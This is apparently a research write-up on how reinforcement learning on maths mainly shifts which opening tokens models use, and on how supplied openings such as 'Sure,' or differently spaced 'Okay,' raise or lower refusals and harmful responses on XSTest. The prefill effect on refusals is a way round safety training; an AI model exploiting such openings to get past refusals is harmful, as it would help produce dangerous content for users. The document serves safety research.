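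The researchers listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model was most likely to write. They then sampled 16 responses with each opening to each of 30 maths problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. This method needs no answer key. When they tried 500 openings on Olmo, the best one scored only 1.1 percentage points higher than their choice.

The table compares the base models with versions trained by zero RL on maths. The method selected a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" for Olmo, and "Alright" and a comma for Qwen3-14B.

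| Test | Olmo 3 7B base | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B base | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% | 72% | 87% | 87% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45% | 86% | 61% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 23% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 27% |

Two tokens gave Olmo all of RL's improvement on MATH-500, but only about half of it on the harder AIME problems. Arbitrary openings did not have this effect, as MATH-500 scores ranged from 27% to 47% across ten openings containing randomly chosen tokens. Longer answers don't explain the gain either, since some openings produced much longer responses but lower scores.

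### What RL does to the opening

Wang and colleagues also trained the base models themselves, using GRPO on 7,500 maths problems for 300 steps with no KL penalty. They gave the base and trained models the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. The KL divergence between them peaked within the first two tokens of the response and then stayed small.

Zero RL made the models' favoured openings much more likely. Olmo's probability of starting a response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" rose from 14% to 65%, and Qwen3-14B's probability of starting with "Alright" and a comma rose from 4% to 58%. These are raw probabilities. The accuracy tests used sampling settings that favoured likely tokens more strongly, and with those settings the Olmo base model already began 28% of its MATH-500 answers with its favoured opening.

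Swapping openings between the Olmo models gives stronger evidence that the opening matters. One model wrote the response through the second token after the first blank line, and the other model continued.

| Who wrote the opening | Who wrote the rest | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

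Almost all of the improvement came from the opening. The researchers also edited a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer so that the model began with the favoured opening about 95% of the time. This raised accuracy about as much as supplying the opening did, and hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary web text.

### How much comes from later words

The opening matters less in some other models and on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training.

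They then let the base model write each response, but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which was about 90% of RL's gain. Most of that gain came from choices after "Alright". Simple rules that inserted words such as "Wait" lowered accuracy.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also finds that RL changes few tokens. With SimpleRL training, token probabilities barely changed at more than 98% of positions. That fits the mixed and mostly small changes in harmful responses that Cho and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 models. But even these few changes could have a large effect on refusals if they occur at the start of the response.

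The two studies of Qwen3-4B-Base also found that RL favoured different openings. After training by Zhang and colleagues, the model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". In Wang and colleagues' run, the probability of starting with "To" rose from 20% to 58%. Both teams used GRPO and rewarded correct maths answers, but their training problems and settings differed. Pretraining data therefore limits which openings are available and useful, but does not fully determine which one RL favours.

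### How "chicken" came to trigger reasoning

"Okay" probably triggers reasoning in Olmo because the last part of its base training included about 149,000 worked examples of reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those examples began with "Okay".

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues repeated part of that training with 10 billion tokens of the same data, but replaced every "okay" with "chicken". They also trained a control model on the unedited data. When a response had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken", the control model solved 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems. Given an algebra problem, it invented a different one about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data solved 37.2%, close to the 38.3% it solved when starting with "Okay". In ordinary sentences, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food.

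The scores are low partly because the training was short. When the team repeated the edit on the full 100 billion tokens, the "Chicken" opening reached 77%.

"Okay" kept working after the replacement because it already had some effect before this stage of training. The researchers removed that effect by also replacing the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a large set of short question-and-answer documents. After "Okay", the model then tended to write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

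These edits show that a word's effect can come from the text that followed it in training, whatever the word means. The same could be true of the words in refusals.

### Two ways to write "Okay"

Researchers already knew that the first few words of a response can make a model look safe or unsafe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that models without safety training appear much safer when their responses have to start with a refusal phrase. In the Llama and Gemma chat models it tested, safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of responses.

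Wang and colleagues tested how the first words of a response affect refusals in the Olmo 3 7B base model. They used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. The prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". The model gave eight responses to each request, and the WildGuard classifier judged separately whether each response refused and whether it was harmful.

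| Supplied opening | Refused unsafe requests | Refused safe requests | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop, a blank line, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| A blank line, then "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

The two "Okay" openings differ only in the punctuation and spacing before the word, yet one led to harmful responses about 200 times as often as the other. The opening that helped with maths also made the model refuse more unsafe requests and slightly fewer safe ones. With the opening "I'm sorry", the model refused in all but 7 of about 1,600 responses to unsafe requests, but it also refused safe ones.

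The sample responses suggest why the two forms of "Okay" differ. With a blank line before "Okay", the model wrote about what the user was asking, much as a reasoning model does. Asked to help with a massacre, it called this "a serious and illegal question" and refused in all eight attempts. With only a space before "Okay", it refused in five of eight attempts and began giving instructions in at least one other. Responses with the space averaged about 140 tokens, compared with 600 with the blank line.

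The researchers compared the model's internal vectors during these responses with its vectors on training documents. Right after the blank line and "Okay", all the closest matches came from worked reasoning examples. With the space, only a quarter did, and the share soon dropped to 4%. This fits the idea that the two forms lead the model to imitate different kinds of text, but similarity between vectors doesn't prove that those documents caused the refusals.

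Refusals account for only part of the fall in harm. About 18% of the responses after the blank line and "Okay" did not refuse, and WildGuard marked only 1% of those as harmful. Some may have discussed the request without answering it.

Starting with reasoning does not make every model safer. Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 chat models with their thinking mode on and off, which changes how the response begins but not the weights. The share of unsafe final answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with thinking on, although the increase in the largest model could be due to chance. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that in models trained to imitate R1, activity along the refusal direction can drop around the first generated token.

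### A worked example

The effect on refusals depends on how much more common the opening becomes and how often the model refuses after it. Let $p$ be the share of responses that begin with the favoured opening, $r_f$ the refusal rate after that opening, and $r_o$ the refusal rate after all others. The overall refusal rate is

$$R = p\,r_f + (1-p)\,r_o$$

Suppose RL raises $p$ from 14% to 65% on harmful requests, as it did for Olmo on maths problems. Suppose also that the model refuses 40% of the time after other openings, and that RL doesn't change what the model writes after any opening.

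| Refusal rate after the favoured opening | Overall rate before RL | Overall rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 40% = 47% | 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 40% = 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 40% = 36% | 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 40% = 21% |

The reward and the shift in openings are the same in all three rows, but refusals rise, stay the same or fall. The change in the refusal rate equals the favoured opening's gain in share times the difference between its refusal rate and that of the other openings, or $0.51 \times (r_f - r_o)$. Refusals therefore stay the same only when the two rates are equal.

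The Qwen3 results suggest that the effect on refusals could differ in direction between models. Wang and colleagues found that the openings that helped with maths lowered refusal rates in the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B base models, much as "Sure" did. A blank line and "Okay" also lowered them. If the openings that RL reinforces carried over to harmful requests, the same maths reward would tend to raise refusals in Olmo and lower them in Qwen3-14B.

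This would fit UniReason's high harmful-response rate, although its base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, may have given harmful responses about as often.

### Does the opening carry over to harmful requests?

The example's most doubtful assumption is that an opening learned on maths problems becomes equally common on harmful requests. Wang and colleagues measured the shift in openings only on maths prompts. For the safety test, they supplied the openings to the base model. The paper and its appendix report no refusal rates for zero RL models.

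The Olmo base model was also unlikely to begin a response to a harmful request with "Okay". When the researchers searched for likely openings on safety prompts, "I", "Sure" and "I'm" ranked highest. "Okay" wasn't in the top 20, so they added it by hand. The base model's share of responses to harmful requests that begin with "Okay" is therefore probably much lower than the 14% in the example.

Changing the maths prompt can remove much of the gain from RL. The Olmo RL-Zero maths model scored 33 points higher than its base model on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but only 18 points higher with another prompt that asked for the answer in a box. Starting the trained model's response to this second prompt with a blank line and "Okay" raised its score from 53% to 78%, which suggests that it often failed to choose a good opening when the prompt was unfamiliar. For Qwen3-14B, the gain from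 RL was 15 points with the training prompt and 3 with another. A harmful request in a chat format is further from the training data than a maths problem with different instructions, so the learned opening may rarely appear there.

The released Olmo maths model provides a rough check. If 65% of its responses to harmful requests had come to start with the blank line and "Okay", and the rest had stayed like the base model's, we would expect from the XSTest results that its refusal rate would rise from 56% to about 73% and its harmful-response rate would fall from 27% to about 10%. Latif and colleagues found differences of only about 4 points, in opposite directions on their two benchmarks.

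The most likely explanation is that the opening did not carry over strongly. But Latif and colleagues used different prompts for the two models, which could have hidden some of the effect. RL may also have changed what the model writes after the opening, at least on harmful requests.

Some base models may not have a useful opening for RL to favour. Wang and colleagues found none for Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt used for Olmo, 94% of Llama's responses contained no recognisable answer, and no opening they tried raised Llama's accuracy above 2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 2 to 3 points from its best openings, because it already wrote out solutions without them. A shift in openings may therefore not explain why its SimpleRL-Zoo version gave fewer harmful responses.

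### How to test the mechanism

Researchers could test the mechanism with the Olmo 3 base model and its RL-Zero maths version. They would give both models the same harmful requests in the same prompt and record the probability of each opening. This takes very little computing power because the models only need to produce a few tokens. If the probabilities were almost the same, a shift in openings could not explain any difference in refusals.

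If the openings differed, the researchers could repeat the swapping experiment with harmful requests, having the base model continue the RL model's openings. If the base model then refused as often as the RL model, the change in refusals would come from the opening, as the amplification hypothesis predicts. If it kept its old refusal rate, RL must have changed how the model continues after the opening, which could reflect a drive to comply or damage to the refusal mechanism.

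The same test should include Qwen3-14B and a version of it trained by zero RL, because Qwen3-14B's favoured opening appears to lower refusals. If refusals rose in Olmo and fell in Qwen3-14B, and both changes could be traced to the opening, that would be strong evidence for amplification. The researchers should use both the training template and a plain dialogue, as in the proposed test of R1-Zero.
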